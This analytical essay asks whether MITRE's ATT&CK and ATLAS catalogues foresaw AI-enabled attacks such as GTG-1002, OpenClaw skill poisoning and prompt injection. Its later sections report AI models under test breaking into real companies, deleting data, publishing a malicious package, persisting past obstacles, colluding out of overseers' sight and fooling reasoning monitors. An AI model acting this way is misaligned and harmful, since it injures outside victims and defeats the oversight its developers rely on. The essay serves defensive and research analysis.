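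Google's threat researchers described a related experiment in November 2025. A program they called PROMPTFLUX prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus tools would not recognise it. The researchers judged it was still in development and could not yet break into a network. Malware that changes its own code dates back to around 1990, and ATT&CK covers it under Obfuscated Files or Information. A language model might vary the code more than older methods did, but the aim and general method would be the same.

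### Malware that a model wrote

Language models can also write malware before an attack. In December 2025, Russian state hackers used two programs that destroy files to attack Polish energy sites, including more than 30 wind and solar farms, as well as a manufacturing company. Investigators believe that a language model wrote one of the programs, LazyWiper, but don't suggest this about the other, DynoWiper, so the two can be compared fairly directly.

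The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists both programs among the additions of April 2026. Both overwrite files on the victim's computer, and this behavior falls under Data Destruction, an entry from 2019. MITRE describes the probable use of AI as part of LazyWiper's history, with no effect on what the program does. A company that could detect a program overwriting thousands of files might have stopped either one.

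AI may matter more for how quickly attackers can produce such programs. Verizon ends its review of the year with VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent wrote in six days, according to jcmunera. Verizon calls this a "point of no return" for the automated development of attack tools. That could be true even if, as Verizon's main conclusion says, AI mainly helped attackers use known methods faster and on a larger scale. Six days of automated work might replace months of a team's time without adding a method to ATT&CK. But defenders who recognise malware by its exact code rather than its behaviour would then face far more new programs.

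jcmunera takes the practical lesson to be that companies should stop treating AI as a separate category of threat and plan around the underlying ATT&CK techniques. This is sensible advice for LazyWiper. It works less well for GTG-1002, where a company could have had a rule for every technique and still been too slow, because its staff expected hours between one step and the next.

### Have attackers used flaws that AI found?

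A model that discovered a new way to attack software would be the clearest counterexample to the claim that AI only speeds up known methods. GTG-1002 is a limited example. MITRE lists vulnerability discovery among the tasks the attackers gave Claude Code. The model analyzed a flaw in a target's web server, wrote a custom exploit for it and used that exploit to get in.

The flaw was a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests to systems that outsiders can't reach. Security researchers have known about this type of flaw for many years. MITRE labels the model's work as Develop Capabilities: Exploits and the break-in as Exploit Public-Facing Application. The model helped to find and exploit this particular flaw, but the method was familiar. A skilled person could have done the same, though probably not at the same pace across 30 targets.

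An intrusion would get the same ATT&CK labels even if a model had discovered an entirely new type of flaw to carry it out, so evidence of invention would have to come from more detailed records, such as reviews of zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no flood of new zero-days through August 2026, which makes a large number of AI-discovered attacks unlikely up to then but does not rule out individual cases.

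AI companies' statements have changed more than the labels. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that they had not yet seen hackers' use of AI produce particularly novel attack techniques. In October 2025, OpenAI still said attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that all the techniques were listed but that the way a model combined them was new. Each company was describing misuse of its own models, so the statements are not consistent measurements over time. The change does fit the dates of the cases, since GTG-1002 came to light only in November 2025.

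All of this evidence also comes from models that were available to attackers at the time. Anthropic's sample ends in March 2026, and GPT-4.1, which the operator in Mexico used for analysis, was already an old model by then. Guru and colleagues contrast the models in their study with Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the general public that could find and exploit flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. Verizon's analysts wrote much of their discussion of AI and software flaws in February 2026 and had to update it in April because models had improved so much. They warned that their finding about familiar techniques might be out of date by the time anyone read it.

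## What does it prove when an attack fits the catalogue?

Analysts could find an ATT&CK entry for nearly every step of the AI-enabled intrusions of 2025 and 2026. But a match is informative only if the analyst could easily have failed to find one, and ATT&CK's entries are so broad that analysts seldom fail. The matches therefore give a company little reason to think that the catalogue already covers what attackers do with AI.

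### The argument from breadth

The case against reading much into a match runs as follows:

1. ATT&CK's broad entries cover almost any action an intruder could take.
2. An analyst will therefore probably find a match whether or not the attack is new.
3. So a high rate of matches is weak evidence that the catalogue anticipated the attacks.

Some attacks have not fit the catalogue. Before 2019, no entry covered the damage done by ransomware, and in December 2020, no technique label covered forging sign-in tokens. Gaps this wide are rare, but how often they appear depends on how specific a label the analyst requires.

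In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the attackers had Claude Code gather data in one place before taking it out of a victim's network. MITRE labels this step Data Staged: Local Data Staging and adds a sentence on how it happened.

| Level | Label or description | What else would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Data Staged | Any intruder who gathers stolen data in one place before removing it |
| Sub-technique | Local Data Staging | The same, if the data stays on the system where the intruder found it |
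| Procedure | Claude Code put extracted data and operational notes into structured text files on local systems | Very little outside this campaign |

Copying files into a folder by hand in 2015 would have received the same two labels. The AI model appears only in the procedure, which MITRE could write only after the attack. ATT&CK had the entry in advance, but the entry is too general to show what was new about the attack.

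Some invented numbers show how little a match can tell us. Suppose that 10% of attacks use a new method, and that analysts find a match for 99% of the familiar attacks and 95% of the new ones. The share of new methods among the matched attacks is then

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%

Finding a match has barely moved the estimated share of new methods from 10%. Now suppose the analysts accept only close matches, which they find for 90% of familiar attacks and 20% of new ones. The share of new methods among the matched attacks falls to about 2.4%. The overall match rate also falls, from about 99% to 83%, even though the stricter test is more informative.

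The automated tool examined in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) is an extreme example of how easily matches can be found. CVEs are the public records of individual software flaws. For each one, the tool takes the type of flaw from the CWE list, follows official links to attack patterns in CAPEC, and then follows links from there to ATT&CK. It found at least one technique for 88.3% of 39,156 flaws from 2024, with a median of eight techniques per labelled flaw.

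The tool gave 53% of the labelled flaws the same sub-technique, which tricks a computer into running the wrong program by changing where it looks for programs. Nobody thinks half of all software flaws work like this. The tool labels a flaw by its general type, and one type can link to dozens of attack patterns. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy concluded that a classifier trained on these labels would learn the structure of the tables rather than how attackers behave. Human analysts are far more careful, but the example shows that a match rate of almost 90% can be close to meaningless.

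### What breadth is good for

Defenders can reasonably reply that they want broad entries. A company that can detect someone gathering unusual amounts of data in one place can do so whether the intruder is a person, a script or a language model. A catalogue that needed a new entry for every new tool would always be out of date. On this view, broad entries are a way of anticipating new techniques, because MITRE described behaviour that intruders would keep needing whatever tools they used.

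This reply is right about what entries are for, but a match still does not show that a company's defence works, because its rule may catch only one of the many procedures under a technique.

Detection products also have no rules for much of the catalogue. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined the October 2022 rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. Each product had rules for between 48% and 55% of ATT&CK's 191 techniques. For the two products that scored their rules by risk, coverage fell to about a quarter when the researchers counted only high-risk rules, which analysts are most likely to act on.

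No product had a rule for 53 of the techniques. For 21 of them, this was probably because no effective way to detect the technique was available, and MITRE warned of this for 14 of the 21. Others happen outside what the products can monitor, such as when an attacker reads about a company on social media. Even a perfect match between an attack and one of these entries would be of almost no use to the company.

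Some direct evidence supports the reply, though. In 2026 a model under test at Anthropic published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had installed it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A defence against malicious packages worked, though slowly, on an intruder that its designers probably never considered.

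### How reliable are the labels?

So far we have assumed that analysts agree on which entry an attack matches. The companies that mapped the 2020 SolarWinds break-in chose different labels, but they may have seen different parts of the attack. Virkud and colleagues could examine labelling more closely because they had the text of the detection rules and could check what each rule would catch.

Thirty-seven threats, such as a particular malicious program, hacking group or software flaw, appeared in the rules of at least two of the three products. For 19 of them, no two products shared any technique label. The products agreed completely on one threat. Across all 37 threats, they agreed on 37 of 296 technique labels, or 12.5%.

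Some of this is harmless, because a hacking group does many things and two products may watch for different ones. For the criminal group FIN7, the three products used 14 techniques between them with no overlap, but this alone doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

Cases in which two rules catch the same behaviour are more telling. Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of a Windows program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled the behaviour as Command and Control, the tactic for communicating with machines the intruder has taken over, while Splunk labelled it as Exfiltration. Both labels are defensible, but they would lead an analyst using Elastic to suspect that someone was controlling the computer and an analyst using Splunk to suspect that someone was stealing data from it.

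When Virkud and colleagues showed MITRE staff these results, one replied that the inconsistency might not be a problem and could even be positive. This is reasonable if the labels are meant to help an experienced analyst understand an alert, but less reassuring if someone is counting matches, since two analysts could each report that every action fitted the catalogue while agreeing on hardly any of the entries. The staff also said the most common misconception they met was that ATT&CK is a complete summary of attack techniques.

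Automated labelling isn't yet accurate enough to settle the question, though it might be consistent. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy trained a small language model on 1,086 flaws that MITRE's analysts had labelled by hand. On flaws it had not seen, its top five suggestions included an average of 67% of the techniques the analysts had chosen, about twice the share found by a simple text comparison. It did much worse on rare techniques. They also tried using a large language model in place of the analysts, but its agreement with them was only about 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding roughly 1,000 of its labels to the training data made the small model worse at rare techniques.

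The small model could suggest only 57 techniques, because the others had too few training examples. When asked for five suggestions, it will return five even for a flaw that resembles nothing on the list.

In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) ran 347 tests on Linux machines, each imitating an attack technique, and asked language models to name the technique from the computer's own record of what its programs did. The best model that a company could run on its own machines had the right technique among its top five answers in 67% of tests. A leading commercial model did 24 to 28 percentage points better, so accuracy may soon stop being the main obstacle. But the tests used only techniques already in ATT&CK, so even a perfect score at recognising them would not show what a model would do with an unlisted one.

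### What a list of actions leaves out

Suppose two intruders each scan a company's servers, break in through a flaw, steal a password, use it to reach a second machine and copy a database. An analyst would give both intrusions the same five labels. But the first intruder is a person who takes three weeks and would have given up if the first few passwords had failed, while the second is an AI agent that takes 40 minutes and would have tried every password it found.

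The labels omit at least four things here:

- Order. A set of techniques doesn't show which step made the next one possible.
- Speed. The same labels apply whether the steps are seconds or weeks apart.
- Persistence, in the ordinary sense of carrying on after a failure. (ATT&CK uses the word for something else, keeping access to a machine.)
- Who decides. The entry is the same if a person, a fixed script or a model chose the step.

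The order of events matters even for choosing the labels. Lupinacci and colleagues give the example of a command that deletes temporary log files, which could be routine housekeeping or the destruction of evidence, and only the surrounding events can show which. Their system therefore builds a graph linking each program to the programs it started and the files it touched, and gives the language model a condensed version. But the list of techniques that the model produces leaves out most of that information.

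Speed also matters because staff who take two hours to respond to an alert might stop the slower intruder at the second machine, but the faster one would already have taken the database.

### Does orchestration need its own entry?

Guru and colleagues want ATT&CK to record some of what it is missing. They name several behaviours that have no identifier, including autonomously orchestrating a whole attack, deciding in real time where to go next, and autonomously selecting targets. They propose "cross-cutting categories" that would apply across techniques, and said in June 2026 that Anthropic was discussing with MITRE how the framework could change. Meanwhile, because such behaviour does not map cleanly to ATT&CK, Anthropic is building its own signals to detect it.

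Positive Technologies took the opposing view of the April entries, that AI changes the scale of attacks and the tools but not the actions. D3 Security writes that "ATT&CK is tracking the behavior, not the tool." MITRE's wording for Generate Content, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, is consistent with this view because it mentions "AI-assisted tools" as only one of several ways to make the material.

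Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary goes further, arguing in a talk summary for MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, a conference for users of the catalogue, that attackers have largely used the same small set of techniques for years and that there is a "strong illusion of change". But his evidence is the use of ATT&CK techniques over time, and the catalogue's categories are broad. If analysts put new behaviour under old labels, technique use will look stable even as attacks change.

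MITRE could apply the considerations that Strom and colleagues list for a new entry to orchestration by a model. Orchestration seems to differ in how the attacker works, and it may call for different detection, such as looking for many varied steps in quick succession. It fits less well as a technique, because a technique is a way of reaching one tactic's goal and orchestration serves every goal. This is a reason to prefer a cross-cutting category to another cell in the matrix.

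The principle of tracking behaviour rather than tools doesn't rule out an entry for letting a model choose the next step in an attack, which is arguably a behaviour. ATT&CK already has entries called Automated Collection and Automated Exfiltration, so MITRE has sometimes treated automation as part of the behaviour.

A label for "used an AI agent" would be of little use. About 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code, an agentic tool, but whether an account used it or an ordinary chat window did not predict how risky the account was. A useful category would have to record how much the attacker left to the model, for example whether a person approved each step, set only the targets, or set only the general aim.

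The company whose model the attacker used might be able to fill that in, but a victim would often have to write "unknown". The two sides of the dispute have different readers in mind. Someone writing a detection rule for stolen passwords can ignore who decided to use them, but someone estimating how many companies one criminal could attack in a week needs to know.

For now, MITRE records the model's role in prose. In its entry on the GTG-1002 campaign, copied at Glexia, MITRE writes that the agents carried out operations "with minimal human involvement", but readers can't search the catalogue for every campaign in which this was true.

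### Attack Flow

In 2022, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released Attack Flow, a format for recording the sequences in which attackers combine techniques, along with a tool for drawing those sequences as diagrams.

The basic unit is an action, which usually carries an ATT&CK label. Arrows run from each action to whatever it made possible. An analyst can add conditions, such as "the user has administrator rights", with different arrows for true and false. Operators show whether the attacker needed all of several steps or just one. In an attack with repeated login prompts, for example, an AND operator would join the stolen password and the user's approval, since neither is enough alone, and an arrow would lead from the operator to the mailbox.

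This format records the order of actions directly. Each action can also have a start and end time, so an analyst who knows the times can record speed, and branches for failed steps can show some of an attacker's persistence. The format has no standard field for whether a person or a model chose a step, so the analyst would have to put that in the description or add an extension.

A collection of such flows could show that a combination was new even when every step was old, which a matrix can't do. Labeling would still be a problem, because two analysts who disagreed about the steps would draw different flows of the same attack. The collection would also need far more detail than most incident reports give. Like the catalogue's entries, a flow describes an attack that somebody has already seen.

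### When the intruder is a model under test

The "A" in ATT&CK stands for "Adversarial", and the framework's tactics describe what an adversary wants. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed intrusions in which nobody had wanted to break into the victim.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents. The company was testing its Claude models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the exercise was a simulation without internet access. But an outside partner had built the exercises, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet. In seven runs, each lasting 10 to 34 hours, the models got into real organisations' systems.

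The table covers the three incidents that Anthropic has studied in depth. The entries are the closest matches to Anthropic's descriptions, and another analyst might well choose others.

| Model | What it did | Entries that fit | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Exploit Public-Facing Application; Data from Information Repositories; Data Destruction | Carried on |
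| Claude Mythos 5 | Published the malicious package on PyPI and used credentials from one of the affected systems to enter a security company's database | Supply Chain Compromise; Valid Accounts | Reasoned that it was in a simulation and carried on |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application | Active Scanning; Exploit Public-Facing Application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

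In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In its July report on the first three incidents, Anthropic said that the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex flaws. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. The catalogue's entries for these attacks predated them by years, so the attacks pass the tests of fit and foresight, but the entries had not helped those two organisations.

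The tactic labels become misleading when investigators use them to work out what an intruder was after, as analysts commonly do. An investigator who saw that someone had copied a company's user data and deleted records would probably suspect theft, sabotage or extortion, but Opus 4.7 was looking for a flag that the company didn't have. The tactics still describe the immediate goal of each step.

The labels also don't explain why the models carried on. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise. By September, it instead blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

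Some of the evidence came from rerunning the models from partway through the incidents with changed information. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded much more to hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance the first time, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

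For a company that wants to prevent a repeat, these differences matter more than the techniques. A clear statement of which systems were in scope might have stopped Opus 4.7, and Anthropic thinks isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. Neither measure would work against a human criminal, and neither can be inferred from the ATT&CK labels.

Mythos 5 also showed a degree of persistence that a label doesn't record. To publish its package it needed an account, which required an email address, which at first required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, failed, and eventually found an email provider that didn't require one. A human participant would probably have realised long before then that the exercise had gone wrong. ATT&CK's Establish Accounts covers only the result.

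Incidents involving other companies' models look similar, though less detail is available. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems after a configuration error by Irregular, an independent testing company. Willison also reported Google's confirmation that its Gemini model had got into three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. Irregular was Anthropic's partner too, so these cases are not independent evidence of how often models do this. Models can also take unauthorised actions without a configuration error. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 did so on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

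OpenAI's case was different. Its models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then breached Hugging Face, the AI platform, as Reuters reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later found that the models had been using an internal message board to help each other with tasks without the company's knowledge. ATT&CK has entries for exploiting flaws, including unknown ones. Its Command and Control tactic covers messages between an attacker and the machines they control, but not advice between accomplices. ATT&CK doesn't list human hackers' conversations with their colleagues either, so this gap isn't specific to AI.

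An entry or category for orchestration would capture some of this, but it would be hard to fill in reliably even with a complete record of the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that read this reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded them too.

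It is also unclear whether MITRE would accept such an incident as evidence for a new technique. Its contribution rules require use by a real adversary and exclude red teams, and a model that breaks into a real company during a test doesn't fit neatly into either category. This didn't matter in Anthropic's incidents because the actions already had entries, but it would matter if a model under test were the first to use a new method on a real victim.

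## Does a catalogue that accepts laboratory demonstrations see further ahead?

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, listed prompt injection in October 2023, three years before ATT&CK did. ATT&CK now requires evidence that a real adversary has used a method, but ATLAS also accepts methods that have worked only in research or in an exercise, so it can list attacks before criminals use them. It has done so in a few cases, but it was late for several of the AI-related attacks of 2025. Most of its entries describe methods that no real attacker has used, as far as MITRE's labels show.

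### Three levels of evidence

In September 2025 MITRE began to give each ATLAS entry a maturity level, which records the evidence behind it:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

MITRE's July 2026 data file for the catalogue, *ATLAS* (2026), contains 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. The table sorts them by the creation date in the file and by their level in July 2026.

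| Entry created | Feasible | Demonstrated | Realized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 10 | 31 | 42 | 83 |
| January to September 2025 | 1 | 33 | 10 | 44 |
| October 2025 to July 2026 | 7 | 28 | 16 | 51 |
| All | 18 | 92 | 68 | 178 |

Going by these dates, ATLAS has more than doubled in size since the start of 2025, while ATT&CK's main list grew by about 8% in two years. Much of ATLAS's growth concerns AI agents. Cunningham and Dotter say a project with banks, security companies and other firms helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now publishes changes monthly.

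The creation dates are approximate. MITRE (2021) counted 47 entries when it launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, but 59 entries in the 2026 file are dated May 2021. The file's record of an attack on PyTorch, a widely used AI software package, is dated February 2022, ten months before the attack happened. Some entries probably became public later than their creation dates, which would make ATLAS look more far-sighted than it was.

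Some maturity levels are also too low. MITRE labels Deepfake-Assisted Phishing "feasible", although the entry cites real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. A company that hid everything below "realized" would not see this technique, even though criminals already use it.

About half of the entries from before 2025 are now realized, but some of them were never predictions, so this isn't the share of MITRE's early predictions that came true. Of the 68 realized entries, 18 link to an ATT&CK counterpart, such as Valid Accounts, and attackers were using many of these methods long before ATLAS existed. Other entries describe attacks on AI that had already happened. The entry for poisoning training data dates from 2021, but in March 2016 users of the website 4chan got Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post abuse. The entry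 for evading an AI model is also from 2021, three years after two people in China began to defraud a local tax system by fooling its face recognition. They eventually collected $77 million.

### Methods that ATLAS listed first

To measure foresight, we need the date of the catalogue entry and the date of a real attack. Three methods in the file have both dates, and the entry came first.

| Method | Entry created | Real attack | Entry was ahead by |
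|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with AI software packages | May 2021 | December 2022 | About 19 months |
| Copying a model by questioning it | May 2021 | Reported by March 2026 | Up to 4 years 10 months |
| Prompt injection | October 2023 | Reported in 2025 | 14 to 25 months |

The case that ATLAS anticipates new techniques is weakest for attacks through software packages. In the PyTorch attack, someone uploaded a malicious package to a public registry under the same name as a component that PyTorch needed, and some users' computers installed it. ATLAS had an entry for this kind of attack on AI software, but it anticipated only a new target for a technique that ATT&CK already listed as Supply Chain Compromise.

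Copying a model is a better example because the method is specific to AI. In 2020, researchers at Berkeley sent text to public translation services, including Google's, and trained a model on the translations. Their copy translated nearly as well as the best commercial systems. MITRE describes the method in Extract AI Model, which it now labels realized. An entry from March 2026 cites an Anthropic report on such attacks and describes how attackers can run large campaigns through companies that resell access to AI models. The real gap may be shorter than the table suggests, because a company could copy a rival's model for years before anyone noticed.

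The early evidence for prompt injection also came from researchers. In January 2023, one of them tested MathGPT, a public app that answered maths questions by running code that a language model wrote. He used prompts to obtain the key for the app's paid access to the model. MITRE recorded this as an exercise and created the prompt injection entries that October. The earliest clearly identified criminal example in the file is malware that Check Point Research described in 2025. It contained instructions aimed at AI tools that analyse suspicious files.

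The ATLAS entry for indirect prompt injection has the same date. MITRE still labelled the technique "demonstrated" in July 2026, but the security company Trellix reports that attackers are using emails and documents to take control of OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in early 2026. If Trellix is right, ATLAS listed the technique more than two years before these attacks, and the label is out of date.

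It is too early to tell whether MITRE's entry on poisoning an agent's memory anticipated real attacks. Many AI assistants store facts and preferences for later conversations, so an attacker who gets a malicious instruction into that memory can influence the assistant long after the first contact. MITRE created the entry in September 2025 and still labelled it "demonstrated" ten months later.

ATLAS's three-year lead over ATT&CK on prompt injection is probably the best evidence for the looser admission rule. Yet Coker reported that there had been few incidents even by August 2026, so a company that acted in 2023 might have spent money well before it needed to. But it could also have limited what its AI assistants could do before giving them access to everyone's files, which is much easier than taking the access away later.

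### Attacks that came before their entries

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident response team investigated a break-in in which attackers had been inside the victim's network for months. The team found a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder keep control of a computer. It communicated through OpenAI's Assistants API, a channel to OpenAI's online service that developers used to build AI assistants.

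Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) explains that the attackers left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account. The backdoor collected the commands, ran them on the victim's computer and left the results in the same account. To anyone watching the network, this looked like a program using a well-known AI service. No AI model took part, and OpenAI's review found that the account had made only limited API calls and had not otherwise used its models.

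ATT&CK already covered this method under its technique Web Service, because SesameOp only used a different kind of legitimate site to pass on instructions. ATLAS had no entry for it until 24 December 2025, when MITRE created AI Service API. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and contributed to the entry, says that SesameOp inspired it. So in this case ATT&CK's older, broader entry anticipated the attack, while ATLAS added its entry only after the incident, despite its looser rule.

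The new entry doesn't fit SesameOp exactly. MITRE defines it as communicating through an AI service "on the victim's system", but the SesameOp attackers apparently used their own OpenAI account, so the victim did not need to be an OpenAI customer.

A separate entry can still help defenders. Microsoft suggests that companies list which programs on their machines contact OpenAI's API, a step that a security team thinking about social networks might not have tried. MITRE also used the incident to look a little further ahead, adding AI Service Web Interface in June 2026. In this variant, malware passes messages through an AI assistant's public web page, so it needs no API key that the provider could cancel. MITRE labels the variant "demonstrated", so if criminals adopt it, ATLAS will have listed it first.

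Two other attacks from 2025 also came before their entries:

| Attack | When it came to light | Closest new ATLAS entry | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, malware that asked a language model for commands | July 2025 | Generate Malicious Commands, November 2025 | 4 months |
| SesameOp | Found July 2025, published November 2025 | AI Service API, December 2025 | 5 months from discovery |
| Postmark, a tool for AI agents that secretly copied users' emails to an attacker | September 2025 | Poisoned AI Agent Tool, January 2026 | 4 months |

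These delays are near the short end of the range for ATT&CK, which was about four months to three years for most of the methods traced earlier. ATLAS also has a specific technique for what LAMEHUG did, while ATT&CK recorded only the program. These are advantages for ATLAS, but they come from responding quickly to incidents.

A looser rule also does not ensure that MITRE lists a published method early. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs described how an attacker could hide instructions in the description of an agent's tool. MITRE could have added an entry for poisoned tools at once, five months before the Postmark case, but the earliest such entry in the July 2026 file dates from January 2026. MITRE was similarly slow to add Golden SAML to ATT&CK.

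ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration. The closest one in ATLAS is Deploy AI Agent, created in January 2026, two months after Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign. It covers attackers who launch an agent inside a victim's systems and let it decide how to reach their goals. MITRE notes that the attackers also give up some control by doing this. GTG-1002's agent worked from the attackers' own computer, so the entry doesn't quite cover that campaign.

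### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can read messages, browse the web, open files and run commands on its user's computer. Users extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code that anyone can publish in an online registry. On 9 February, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced a rapid study of attacks on OpenClaw.

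The report, MITRE (2026), examined four cases, and researchers were responsible for all of them:

- On 25 January, a researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that were open to the internet, and was able to obtain passwords and run commands through them.
- On 26 January, researchers demonstrated a skill with a hidden malicious prompt. They also exploited flaws in the registry to make it look popular, with more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
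- On 1 February, a researcher showed that a single click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer.
- On 3 February, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent, which would then take further orders from an attacker's server.

MITRE writes that it discovered "seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw", but also that all the techniques were fairly mature and that someone had already demonstrated or used each one elsewhere. Both statements can be true only if "new" means new to ATLAS. The report doesn't identify the seven, but the July data file has six entries dated 30 January 2026 that match the report's findings.

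| Entry | Links to an ATT&CK counterpart | Level in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned AI Agent Tool | No | Realized |
| AI Agent, used to relay an attacker's commands | No | Demonstrated |
| Malicious Link | Yes | Demonstrated |
| Escape to Host | Yes | Demonstrated |
| Exploitation for Credential Access | Yes | Demonstrated |
| Exploitation for Defense Evasion | Yes | Demonstrated |

The seventh was probably an entry on publishing poisoned tools, which MITRE seems to have merged into a broader technique in July.

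Four of the six entries are methods that ATT&CK already listed, applied to a new target. Escape to Host, for example, means breaking out of a restricted environment into the computer that runs it. Only the two entries about agents could count as new techniques, and the Postmark attacker had used a poisoned tool against other agents four months earlier.

Criminals' use of OpenClaw is a good test of the demonstrations. The security company Conscia describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which scans found 341 malicious skills, 12% of the registry, and later more than 800. The researchers were right that attackers would use the registry. But reports of the campaign appeared at the beginning of February, so the new entry gave defenders a few days' warning at best.

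Many of the criminals also used a simpler method than the researchers had. In the demonstration, a hidden prompt got the agent to run the malicious code. In the attacks Trellix describes, criminals used the skill to trick the user into pasting a command or installing a fake companion program, which then stole data. This is ClickFix, which ATT&CK had listed since March 2025. MITRE's definition of AI Agent Tool Poisoning, as revised in July 2026, suggests that a skill that only delivers ordinary malware may belong under malicious packages instead. A company that filtered hidden prompts to stop the demonstrated attack could still have missed the criminals' version, but training its staff about pasted commands might have helped.

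### The cost of false alarms

A catalogue that lists more methods in advance will also list more that attackers never use. Of the 59 entries that MITRE dates to May 2021, 32 still had no recorded real-world use five years later. Those 32 include working out whether a particular person's data was in a model's training set, and flooding an AI system with junk data to waste analysts' time. Some may have been used without anyone noticing, and others may still be used, but a security team has to decide what to work on this year.

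Suppose a catalogue lists 100 methods that no attacker has used, and attackers will take up ten of them in the next two years. A company has time to prepare for ten. If it chooses at random, it will on average prepare for only one of the methods that attackers take up. If it waits for evidence of real use, it wastes no effort on the 90 that attackers ignore, but it is late for all ten that they adopt. (These numbers are invented, and a good security team would do better than chance.)

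MITRE sensibly labels the evidence and lets users filter by it, though the deepfake entry shows that the labels need better upkeep. The effort wasted on a false alarm also depends on the defence. In its OpenClaw report, MITRE recommends restricting the tools an agent can use on untrusted data to defend against five of the techniques. A company that does this wastes little effort if attackers never use two of the five, but it would waste much more if it had written a separate detection rule for each technique.

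Defenders cannot yet do much about some entries. MITRE listed the countermeasures for three of the OpenClaw techniques as "Still Under Investigation". D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive methods, reproduces the entry for using an AI agent to relay commands, but its *AI Agent* page defines none of the files, programs or other objects that would link the attack to particular defences. An early entry without advice can still prompt research, but it does little for a company that needs protection now.

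The demonstrations in ATLAS also reflect what researchers choose to study. At least seven of the 13 case studies available at its 2021 launch were exercises, and many of the early ones involved fooling systems that classify images, emails or malware. By September 2025 the focus had moved to agents. MITRE worked with Zenity on that month's release and added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all about agents or the data they can access. By July 2026 MITRE had labelled one of the 15 "realized" and the other 14 "demonstrated".

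Zenity has a commercial interest in convincing companies that agents are dangerous. It also employs people whose job is to attack agents, so it may well see problems before others do. Ten months is not long enough to judge its entries. The greater risk is that specialists in AI security, who study ways to manipulate models, will overlook attacks that don't involve manipulating them. SesameOp used an AI company's servers as a convenient place to leave messages, without manipulating any model. An expert on ordinary malware was perhaps more likely to think of that.

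### Predicting attacks from their causes

ATT&CK and ATLAS both list what attackers do. Another approach is to list the mistakes that make attacks possible and look for the same mistakes in a new system. Lough (2001) tried this in his Virginia Tech thesis, *A Taxonomy of Computer Attacks with Applications to Wireless Networks*. He argued that most successful attacks exploited the same errors that had caused problems in computers for thirty years, because designers of new systems had not learned from them.

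Lough reduced these errors to four "improper conditions", which give his taxonomy the name VERDICT:

- Validation: the system accepts a message, a user or some data without checking it properly.
- Exposure: the system leaves something open that outsiders should not be able to reach.
- Randomness: a value that should be unpredictable is not.
- Deallocation: the system fails to clear away information after it has finished with it.

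He then applied the four conditions to the Wi-Fi standard, IEEE 802.11, which was still fairly new, and reported finding numerous vulnerabilities. This was closer to prediction than anything in ATT&CK, because he was looking for weaknesses in a design rather than recording break-ins.

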